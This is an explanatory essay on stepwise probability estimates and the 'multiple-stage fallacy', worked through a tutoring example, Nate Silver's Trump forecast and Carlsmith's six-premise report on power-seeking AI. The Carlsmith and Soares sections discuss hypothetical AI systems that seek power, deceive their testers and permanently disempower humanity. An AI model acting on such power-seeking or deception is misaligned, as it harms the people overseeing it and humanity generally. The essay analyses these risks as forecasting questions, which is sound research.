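# The multiple-stage fallacy and stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

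## What a stepwise estimate is and what the charge against it says

A forecaster makes a stepwise estimate by listing the steps that lead to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. Suppose a tutor wants to know how likely a new student is to qualify as a surveyor. She has to pass three exams, in law, valuation and construction, all in the same week. The tutor has met her once and gives her a 50% chance of passing each exam. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that she qualifies.

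That is probably too low. If she passes law and valuation, she most likely prepared properly, so the tutor should then put her chance of passing construction above 50%.

Some writers on artificial intelligence use the same procedure to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Typical steps are that people become able to build very capable AI systems, that they build and deploy them, that some of the systems pursue goals their makers never intended, and that humanity fails to stop them. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a modest result even when each one is fairly high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks catastrophe very likely, argued in 2016 that a list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's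 six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's nomination.

In the AI case, the estimate is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Definitions vary by author, so two people can quote the same p(doom) and disagree a good deal. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some versions also include the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating the figure. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, one question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and set no date. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above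 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The survey question also covered later extinction and permanent disempowerment, so anyone who shares Hubinger's view should answer it with a number at least as high as his.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A has happened. Formally, it is the share of A's probability in which B happens too:

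P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero.

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the formula gives the probability that both happen. Treat "A and B" as a single event, repeat the move with a third event C, and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is a theorem that holds for any number of steps, whether the events are independent or make each other more or less likely. If a stepwise estimate is wrong, the error is in the probabilities used or the choice of steps, so the dispute can't be about multiplication itself.

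The surveying student's case shows how much the choice of numbers matters. Suppose the tutor thinks there is a 50% chance that she has prepared. A prepared student passes any given exam with probability 90%, an unprepared one with probability 10%, and the three results are independent given whether she prepared. Before the exams, her chance of passing each one is 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. After she passes law, the probability that she prepared rises from 50% to 90%, and her chance of passing valuation becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two passes, the probability that she prepared is nearly 99%, and her chance of passing construction is about 89%.

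| Step | Unconditional | Conditional on earlier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes law | 50% | 50% |
| Passes valuation | 50% | 82% |
| Passes construction | 50% | 89% |
| Product | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The tutor's first answer was too low by a factor of almost three, although each number in the middle column is the correct probability of passing that exam considered on its own. The error came from multiplying those numbers together, when the formula requires the probability of passing each exam given that the student passed the earlier ones. Preparation is a common cause, a single factor that makes several steps more likely together. If preparation completely determined the results, the student would pass all three exams or none, and the right answer would be 50%. If passing some exams made passing the others less likely, the answer could be as low as zero. Three events with a probability of 50%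 each can have any joint probability from zero to 50%, and it is 12.5% when the events are independent.

### The three alleged errors

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, sets out Yudkowsky's charge, which bundles together three errors.

- **Conditioning error:** the forecaster judges a later step without updating enough on the supposition that the earlier steps happened.
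- **Omitted routes:** the outcome can come about without passing through every listed step.
- **Probability compression:** people state probabilities that lie nearer the middle of the scale than they should.

The tutor made the first of these mistakes in its crudest form, since he used no conditional probabilities at all. Arbital also describes a subtler form, in which the forecaster knows he needs conditional probabilities but still adjusts them too little, because imagining a surprise changes a person's mind less than experiencing one.

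A stepwise estimate can be too low if it omits other routes to the outcome. An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Qualifying by examination is conjunctive, because a candidate must pass all three exams. Suppose the professional body also admits, based on work experience, one in ten of those who fail at least one exam. Her chance of qualifying is then 36.5% plus a tenth of the remaining 63.5%, or about 43%. The chain rule still gives the right probability of three passes, but this understates her chance of qualifying because it leaves out admission through work experience.

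*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same correction for AI. It splits the probability of an existential outcome E into P(E and C) and P(E and not C), where C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe. The second term covers cases where humanity ends up permanently disempowered without such a catastrophe, perhaps gradually. The estimate therefore also depends on how a forecaster defines p(doom). A list of steps towards a violent takeover may be complete if doom means extinction by takeover, but not if it also includes a slow loss of control.

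Compression can make the estimate too low even when no step is missing and every probability is properly conditional. If the tutor updates correctly but dislikes giving more than 70% for anybody's exams, he multiplies 50%, 70% and 70% and gets 24.5%, a third below the correct 36.5%. Arbital adds that a sceptic who wants a small answer will feel tempted to list more steps. With correct probabilities this would not lower the answer, because splitting one step into two leaves the product unchanged. If a 90% step becomes two equally likely steps, each needs about 95%. Someone who thinks 95% is too confident and writes 80% for each gets 64% instead of 90%.

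People who make such estimates often know all this. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 there would be artificial general intelligence able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a forecast about timing, not directly about catastrophe. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4%. They then conceded that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". To see whether theirs was fair, they checked it for neglected parallel paths and for conditional probabilities that had drifted towards their unconditional values. They concluded that it had neither problem.

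Their defence on the second count shows that conditioning can raise or lower an estimate. If the technical steps succeed, they expect chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than otherwise, which raises some later probabilities. They also expect more war and regulation, which lowers others. A forecaster who forgot to condition these last probabilities on technical success would set them too high.

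Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't include probability compression on their checklist, and it is the harder charge for them to answer. For ten steps to reach a joint probability of 10%, they need to average about 79% each (using the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that getting above 10% seems to take "probabilities that feel unreasonably high". They may be right about their particular steps, and they argue for each one at length. But under the compression charge, forecasters should distrust the feeling that a probability is too high.

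### How the charge differs from the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is a much older and better-studied mistake, and it usually has the opposite effect, making probability estimates too high rather than too low. People commit it by rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. In the standard example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Many then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

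The conjunction fallacy breaks a rule of probability, so an observer can detect it without knowing anything about Linda. The multiple-stage fallacy is unusual, and difficult to prove, because a person can commit it without breaking any such rule. The tutor who will not go above 70% has three numbers that are consistent with their product, and only facts about the student can show that they are too low.

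Breaking a vivid story into steps is a natural remedy for the conjunction fallacy, because it makes people notice how many things have to happen. But Arbital warns that learning about the conjunction fallacy may make readers find an overlong list of steps more persuasive than they should. The opposite worry is just as reasonable. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, points out that using very few premises can hide how many separate claims a conclusion depends on.

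### Three claims that people run together

Critics of stepwise estimates tend to shift between three claims: that the method can mislead, that it usually gives answers that are too low, and that a particular estimate is too low. These claims need very different evidence.

A single example, even an invented one like the surveying student, is enough to show that the method can mislead. Hardly anyone disputes this. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky, readily accepts it and also agrees that taking in a string of hypothetical surprises is really hard.

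The claim that the method usually errs low is about frequencies, so anecdotes can't establish it, however many there are. Even if forecasters are well calibrated, about two in every hundred events that they put at 2% will happen, and those are the ones people remember and write about. To test the claim, someone would need to collect stepwise forecasts without looking at how they turned out, then count whether the "2%" events happen closer to 2% or 10% of the time. Kaufman notes that Yudkowsky offered two examples, and asks for many more. As evidence for the method, he also says that businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate directly. He gives no figures, though, and a business can usually measure its rates on past customers, which nobody can do for the steps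 to an AI catastrophe.

Even if stepwise estimates were proven to err low, that would justify abandoning them only if the alternatives did better on the same questions. Yudkowsky advised giving up the approach altogether, as "a doomed methodology". But a gut estimate of the whole may also be biased, and as Carlsmith remarks, a possible bias in one method does not show that another is preferable.

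To show that a particular estimate is too low, a critic has to examine its individual steps. Kaufman multiplied a series of probabilities and got a low chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky cited the result as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every number conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. The main alternative route he could see was physical revival, instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and he put that below 0.1%. He may be wrong about either point, but a critic who thinks so can dispute the specific numbers, and naming the fallacy adds nothing to that criticism.

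Estimates of AI catastrophe have the further problem that nobody has an independent figure to check them against. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency, and no dependable theory from which to deduce a probability. They oppose using such numbers in public policy but do not object to academics forecasting the risk. Their argument applies equally to people who call someone else's estimate too low, since those people also need to explain how they know the true figure is higher.

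A critic can still argue from the forecaster's own beliefs. Suppose the forecaster gave a step 60%, but agrees on reflection that he would give it 90% once he properly imagines that the earlier steps have happened. His total should then rise by half if his other estimates stay the same, though the same review may show that he set another step too high.

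## Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Trump's nomination

In August 2015, when Donald Trump led the polls in a field of 17 Republican presidential candidates, Nate Silver gave him a 2% chance of winning the nomination in an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". The forecast became Yudkowsky's main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver founded FiveThirtyEight, a website that covers politics and sport with statistics. According to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, Silver had predicted the winner in 49 of the 50 states in 2008 and in every state in 2012.

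A candidate wins the nomination by getting a majority of the delegates at the party's national convention. Most delegates must follow their state's vote on the first ballot, but if nobody gets a majority, there are further ballots and many delegates can switch. Silver named his stages Free-for-all, Heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), Winnowing, Delegate accumulation and Endgame. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six halves gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

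Silver's doubts about the later stages came largely from a theory of how parties choose their nominees. In September 2015 he told an audience in New York that Trump was "not really a Republican", according to Business Insider's *Nate Silver* (2015). Trump was far to the right on immigration but wanted to tax the rich. Silver thought that if voters stuck with Trump, party leaders might change the primary rules to stop him, because the nomination was partly theirs to give. This matched *The Party Decides*, a political science book which argues that parties settle on candidates who are electable and share the party's positions. Silver also gave little weight to early polls. Hillary Clinton had led the Democratic field in September 2007 and Rick Perry the Republican field in 2011, and both lost the nomination.

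He raised his estimate slowly. He put it at about 5% on CNN in September, according to Grabien's *Nate Silver*. In November he put Trump's odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", and in December he added a note to the August article saying that the hardest hurdles were still to come, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. That month he also told WNYC Studios that Trump's lead was only 6% or 8% of the public, about the same share as had once told a pollster that the moon landings were staged. By early January his estimate was 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*.

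The January figure is higher than the August article implied. Trump had survived the first two stages and had four left, which at 50% each would give him about a 6% chance. To reach 12 or 13%, Silver must have been giving the remaining stages about 60% each on average. Other news may explain some of the increase, but it is what one would expect if Silver had underestimated in August how much early success would change his mind.

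### Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky posted his criticism on Facebook in March 2016. He had previously called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people commit it while warning others against the conjunction fallacy, but he changed the name after a reader pointed out a problem with it. Yudkowsky admitted that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance, and that a low starting probability "might not have been crazy".

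Yudkowsky objected to the last two stages. By his count, Trump had already passed the first four, so Silver's estimates implied a 50% × 50%, or 25%, chance of nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably imagined the Trump he knew in August trying to collect delegates, and that he should instead have asked what he would believe about Trump after watching him make it through to March.

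Yudkowsky also used the case to illustrate probability compression. He guessed that the 74% combined about a 90% chance of accumulating enough delegates with an 80% chance of then winning the convention. He said those two numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them up. The figures on Arbital are reversed, with 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. Both breakdowns are illustrations, and the real prices had a different structure.

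Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, combined prices from several markets. Trump's chance of nomination rose from 74% to 80% on March 15, when five states voted. The 80% included a 64% chance of winning on the first ballot and a 16% chance of winning at a convention that went to further ballots. Bettors therefore thought a fifth of Trump's chance came from winning without securing a majority beforehand. Anyone who treated a delegate majority as a required step would have left this route out.

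Yudkowsky said that omitted routes did not seem critical to Silver's forecast. Arbital disagrees, because Trump eventually gathered so many delegates that no convention fight took place. That looks more like a conditioning error than an omitted route. Given a secure majority, Trump's chance of surviving the Endgame was close to 100%, but Silver put it at 50%.

Silver did not accept the bettors' reasoning either. At the start of April, they gave Trump a 56% chance of the nomination and put the chance of a convention with several ballots at 63%, according to figures Political Wire (2016) quotes from Silver. If those prices were right, Trump had at most a 37% chance of winning on the first ballot, so at least 19 of his 56 percentage points had to come from later ballots. Silver thought that was probably wrong, because delegates would abandon Trump once they could. Trump won on the first ballot,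 so Silver's view of later ballots was never tested.

### What the market price can show about the August forecast

The comparison with the market is a better argument than pointing out that Trump won. Arbital repeats the concession that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low probability in advance, and a low total is compatible with a high chance in the last two stages. Suppose Silver had kept his 2% total but given Trump a 74% chance if he got through the first four stages. He would then have needed to put the chance of getting that far at 2.7%, or about 41% for each of the four. Those numbers may be too pessimistic, but they would have been consistent with the market price in March.

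However, in August Silver needed the probability that Trump would win given only that he passed four stages, not 74%. The 74% came from bettors in March, who also knew how Trump had passed those stages, which rivals were left, how the delegate rules were helping him and that party leaders had failed to stop him. Rothschild notes, for example, that Ted Cruz and John Kasich were splitting the vote against Trump. From what was known in August, Trump could equally have passed the four stages narrowly and faced a single strong opponent.

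The correct August figure is an average of Trump's chances after passing the four stages, taken over all the ways he could pass them and weighted by how likely each way looked at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that there were two equally likely ways. In one, Trump arrives in a commanding position and has a 74% chance from there. In the other, he barely passes and has a 20% chance. The correct conditional probability in August is then 47%, even if he later turns out to be in the commanding position. The average would fall to Silver's 25% only if the commanding position made up about 9% of the cases.

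If Silver's 25% was right in August and bettors' later prices were well calibrated, a price of 74% or more could follow the fourth stage at most about a third of the time (25 divided by 74). Otherwise the average price would be above 25%. The gap between 25% and 74% counts against Silver's number, but an event with a probability of up to one third is weak grounds for calling that number a clear error.

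Market prices also moved a lot. The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* put Trump at 34% on Betfair less than three weeks before the Iowa vote, and its *Donald Trump now has a 51 percent chance* reported that he first passed 50% on the day of the vote. *Do betting markets outperform election polls?* (Wood, 2016) reports that his price fell by more than 30 points after he lost Iowa to Cruz, then recovered when he won New Hampshire. The last column below shows what Silver's 50% per stage implied for the remaining stages.

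| Date | Silver | Bettors | Implied by 50% per remaining stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | 2% | about 10% | 1.6% |
| January 2016 | 12–13% | 34% | 6% |
| Day of the Iowa vote | – | just over 50% | 6% |
| March 15 | – | 74%, then 80% | 25% |
| Start of April | – | 56% | 25% |

If Yudkowsky had written two weeks later, the gap would have been 31 points instead of 49. Wood also found that bettors had been slow to take Trump seriously. Their favourite was Jeb Bush until October 2015, even though he had by then been in single digits in national polls for more than three months, and then they switched to Marco Rubio.

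The figure of about 10% for August 2015 is useful because it involves no hindsight. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the betting site Bovada offered 7/1 against Trump's nomination on August 6. Those odds imply a probability of 12.5%, but bookmakers build in a margin, and the implied probabilities for the nine candidates in the report add up to about 119%. Scaling them down to 100% gives Trump 10.5%, or slightly less if the eight candidates not in the report had any chance.

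Combining this with the March price gives a rough idea of where Silver differed from the bettors. If Trump had a 10.5% chance overall, and 74% once he had passed four stages, his chance of passing those four was about 14%. Silver's estimate was 6%. By the bettors' figures, Silver was too low by a factor of just over two on the first four stages and three on the last two. This uses a March price in place of an August judgment, which is also the weakness of Yudkowsky's comparison. But replacing 74% with a lower figure, such as 50%, only moves more of the shortfall to the first four stages, so much of the disagreement was about whether Trump would get as far as March.

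### Silver's and Wang's explanations

In May 2016, Silver wrote two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, which was mostly about politics, he blamed the weakness of the Republican Party as an institution, the enormous media coverage of Trump, and his failure to see how far appeals to cultural grievance would carry a candidate with unorthodox policies.

The second, "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump", was about forecasting. "We didn't just get unlucky," Silver wrote. FiveThirtyEight normally used statistical models, but its early numbers for Trump were what he called "subjective odds", or educated guesses. He also admitted to changing his mind too slowly. Morris reports that Silver didn't build a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. Morris points out that a model fitted to so few cases might not have done much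 better.

Silver also thought he had read too much into the historical record. Some six to eight earlier candidates had resembled Trump, and none had won the nomination. Taking that record as the true success rate would give Trump no chance at all. The usual way to avoid this is to start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, which gives a probability of (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) for the next case. That is 12.5% after no successes in six attempts and 10% after none in eight. Silver concluded that 10 to 12% would have been a reasonable starting point, close to Bovada's odds at the time.

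Sam Wang, who runs the Princeton Election Consortium, a site that forecasts elections from polls, criticised Silver before anybody voted. In January 2016 Wang (2016), in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, called Trump the strongest Republican front-runner since George W. Bush and said his nomination seemed probable. He thought that analysts committed to *The Party Decides* found it hard to accept the polls, and that the six stages now resembled "non-data" punditry. In May Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, went further and suspected that people at FiveThirtyEight resisted the evidence because they disliked Trump, a form of motivated reasoning.

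Wang's criticism applies better to Silver's slowness in the autumn than to the August number. By Wang's own account, Trump might still have been a flash in the pan in July 2015 and became recognisable as a serious contender at some point between then and January. Wang (2016) responded to Silver's second account in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. He agreed that the lack of a real model was a mistake but rejected the revised 10 to 12%, which he thought was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have published it if Trump had lost. That suspicion about Silver's motives is fair, but the bookmakers' odds from August suggest that the number was reasonable.

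Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, blamed the multiplication, which neither man had done, and complained that Silver's own explanations had missed the point. They mainly objected that the stages have common causes and that winning one brings momentum for the next. They also applied Silver's calculation to the whole field. Every candidate has to attract attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates, so if each had a 50% chance at every stage, each of the 17 would have a 1.6% chance of the nomination. Those chances add up to about 27%, but they should total 100% because somebody has to win. The average chance must be close to 1 in 17, or 6%, and Trump's lead in the polls suggested that his was higher.

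The calculation for 17 candidates shows that 50% per stage cannot be right for everyone, but not that it was wrong for Trump. Silver believed that the party would resist Trump in particular, and could have given Bush or Rubio much higher numbers. The calculation also cannot settle whether Silver assumed that the stages were independent. If he meant 50% as Trump's chance of surviving each stage after reaching it, he was using conditional probabilities, and the complaint becomes that they were too low.

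The explanations are compatible. A forecaster who believes that the party will stop Trump has a reason to lower his odds at the winnowing, the delegate count and the convention. But if Trump has survived the winnowing, the party is probably weaker than the forecaster believed, so the forecaster should lower his odds by less at the later stages. On this reading, Silver's individual numbers were low because the theory was mistaken, and dividing the forecast into stages let him apply the same doubt several times.

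Evidence also suggests that the theory, or something like it, could produce the low forecast without multiplication. The Center for Politics, which publishes election forecasts, called Trump's nomination "doubtful in the extreme" in the summer of 2015. The Cook Political Report found few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters who thought he could win. Silver wrote in August that the campaign would fail "by one means or another", which sounds like a judgment about the campaign as a whole.

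### How much one nomination can prove

Silver remarked in his second account that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from a single event. The event does provide some evidence, though. Someone who gave Trump a 10% chance assigned five times as much probability to his nomination as someone who gave him 2%. If those are the only two views considered, the nomination multiplies the odds in favor of the first by five. A person who initially thought there was a 20% chance that 10% was the better figure should now put that chance at about 56%.

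The same calculation doesn't carry over to stepwise estimates in general, because Yudkowsky didn't pick Silver's article at random. He noticed it in March, when Trump was already close to winning. If a 2% forecast picked at random came true, that would be five-to-one evidence that such events happen 10% of the time rather than 2%. The factor of five shrinks towards one if critics choose forecasts that already look wrong. The cryonics estimate he criticised in the same post doesn't solve this problem, because nobody yet knows how cryonics will turn out.

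Even a blindly chosen example would not show what caused the mistake. Silver multiplied through a list of stages, but he also relied on a theory about parties, distrusted early polls and had no model, and one result cannot show how much each of these contributed. The cleanest test would be to have the same forecaster make both a stepwise estimate and a direct one from the same information. The 5% that Silver gave on CNN a few weeks after the article comes closest. It was more than twice his stepwise figure and about half of what the bookmakers' odds had implied in August, so multiplication may have lowered his number, and he may have underrated Trump even without it. It is a poor test, though, because several weeks of news had come in between and he may have reached the 5% partly by counting one stage as passed.

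## Carlsmith's six-premise report and Soares's objection

Nate Silver published his forecast before Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, but Joseph Carlsmith knew about the criticism when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and discussed it there. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, released the report in April 2021. He multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the chance was above 77% and that the six-step structure had helped push Carlsmith's figure down.

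Both men gave a number for every step, so it is possible to see where the gap between them comes from.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises are about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith worries that an APS system with faulty objectives may try to take power and keep it, because power helps with almost any objective. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

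Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. The short names in the left column are for reference.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
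| Serious failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, because developers who use machine learning select systems for their behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. But the premise also requires that the dangerous systems look good enough to deploy. He thought that ordinary testing would expose many of the problems, unless a system deceived its testers, and that regulation, liability and fear of harm would deter companies from deploying systems they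 were unsure about. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of losing control of the world, and that people would have a chance to respond.

Carlsmith gave an 80% chance to the incentives premise, which requires strong incentives to build APS systems in particular. Most of the remaining 20% covers worlds where specialised tools do the work without planning or strategic awareness. A critic on the forum LessWrong later complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that acts on its own plans, but accepted the correction after two other participants objected.

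He did not define "strong", though, and the participants also disagreed about what it meant. One offered to bet on the premise and suggested spending of more than $1 billion a year as a reasonable test. The person who had corrected the critic put the premise at 90 to 95%, because other kinds of system might become more competitive before anyone could build APS systems. Raising the premise to 100% only increases the total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

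Carlsmith treated all these numbers as tentative. He wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that raised the estimate to above 10%, without giving reasons or new numbers for the premises.

The best clue to Carlsmith's reasons is in his reply to Soares, where he said he had been thinking about changing the disempowerment premise, because worlds where AI does $1 trillion of damage and worlds where it takes over completely might overlap more than he had allowed. For that change alone to bring the total to 10%, the probability of disempowerment would have to rise from 40% to about 78%.

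### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith lists three worries about multiplying the premises, and they match the three alleged errors. He accepts that his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, calls his figure a lower bound, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for those routes.

Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises in an appendix, as a first step toward reducing compression and possibly conditioning error. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty, and 20% to the claim that deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he also rounded to 5%.

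If a reluctance to give high probabilities had lowered Carlsmith's six-premise total, the total should have risen when he cut the premises to three. It didn't, but this is weak evidence in his favour, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also warned that the exercise did little to remove bias, since he was so used to thinking in six premises. The two totals are slightly inconsistent. If all six premises are true then so are the three, so the shorter version should give at least 5.1%. It falls short by half a percentage point, which is a small error, but the kind one would expect from someone fitting new numbers to a total he already had.

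The appendix also reverses the premises so that they describe humanity being fine. Carlsmith did this because some readers may think it more respectable to give any claim a low probability. In the six-premise version, each new number is 100% minus the old one, so the chance of safety has to come out at about 95%. Reversing the premises may help a reader notice that a number feels wrong, but it can't show that the original total was right.

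### Soares's objection

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021), Soares worried that Carlsmith's numbers were mostly a product of the method. He argued that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up with a total of around 1 in 2^n, the same as if they had given every step 50%. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

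Soares also objected to the reversed version, in which humanity survives if any one of several things goes well. The same cautious habit then pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64 for six steps and 7 in 8 for three. He wanted Carlsmith to consider instead a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

The match with the geometric mean is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soares's argument gives no reason to expect an estimate midway between the six-step and three-step answers. If caution had kept Carlsmith's probabilities near 50% in both versions, his totals would have been near 1.6% and 12.5%. He got 5.1% and 4.6%. The geometric mean of his probabilities was 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one, and it had to change with the number of premises for the total to stay about the same.

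Soares has a better case if one looks at the six numbers individually. Four of them are 65%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 6.8%, close to the 6.3% that four estimates of 50% would give. The incentives and catastrophe premises reduce the product by only about another quarter, so nearly all of the low total comes from four premises on which Carlsmith was close to undecided. He may have been right to be undecided, and to show otherwise Soares had to argue that the evidence supports more extreme numbers. He spent most of his comments doing that.

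### How much of the gap is about AI

Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was a bit low. He then guessed that the six premises would give him a lower total, tried them on the spot, and got 69%. The last column shows his number divided by Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
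| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Serious failures | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

Soares took the fall from 77% to 69% as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself. The fall is also a rough measure of how much the number of steps matters. Doubling the steps cut his estimate by a tenth, whereas he and Carlsmith differ by a factor of 13 on the same six premises. The effect could easily be larger for Carlsmith, because Soares was trying to resist it and gave almost every step a probability of 90% or more, so multiplying the steps together did little to lower his total.

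Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for a factor of more than five in the difference between the two estimates. Soares thought the alignment problem only had to be too hard to solve between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. He expected that period to be chaotic, with developers retraining a system until it stopped showing signs of dangerous plans, or deploying a system they knew to be unsafe because a rival state had already done so. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough for researchers to learn about the real problem from them. He also expected long delays before large-scale use, as with electricity and self-driving cars.

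They disagreed about disempowerment for similar reasons. Soares thought very few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage but not kill everyone, so the world would probably not get a warning on that scale. If it did, he expected people to waste it, as he thought they were wasting the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by turning off the internet. He thought this would lead to research bans and intense international coordination, and he cited the reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares agreed that such an event might have that effect but thought the event itself was very unlikely.

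These are disagreements about technology and politics that a different method would not remove, but the method could have affected how strongly Carlsmith expressed his side. Soares argued that if the first few steps of a list come true, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the later steps deserve very high probabilities. If Carlsmith fully accepted this argument and adopted Soares's numbers for incentives, serious failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, his total would rise to 23%, more than four times his original figure and a third of Soares's. The rest of the gap comes from feasibility and alignment difficulty. To close it, Carlsmith would also have to change his mind about when APS systems will arrive and how hard it is to make them safe.

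So 23% is a generous allowance for the method's effect, because it treats every difference on those four premises as Carlsmith's mistake. It leaves out any compression in the other two premises, but Carlsmith gave substantive reasons for doubting that alignment would be difficult, and there is no sign that he would have said 90% if asked about that premise alone. His own explanation was that giving some weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions added up. Before discussing the method, Soares also said that a gap between 5% and 77% implied a significant disagreement about the subject itself.

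### How many steps the argument really has

Carlsmith replied that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that whoever sets it out should try to capture it. His report had already said that some conclusions need many things to be true. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The prediction requires several unlikely things, and judging it as a single event would hide them. A blanket rule against long lists of premises would therefore be a mistake.

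He thought the person writing the list should also look for whatever connects the steps and make it a separate premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should directly estimate how likely he was to have that skill, and then allow for the chance that he could win without it. The surveying student's case worked the same way, since asking whether she had prepared gave the right answer.

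A connecting factor is harder to identify for AI. Carlsmith's candidates were a very fast increase in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how the world responds, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The last could connect premises even when the underlying facts are largely separate, as the difficulty of alignment and the arrival date of APS systems seem to be. If events bore out several of Yudkowsky's predictions, a forecaster would have reason to trust him more on the rest.

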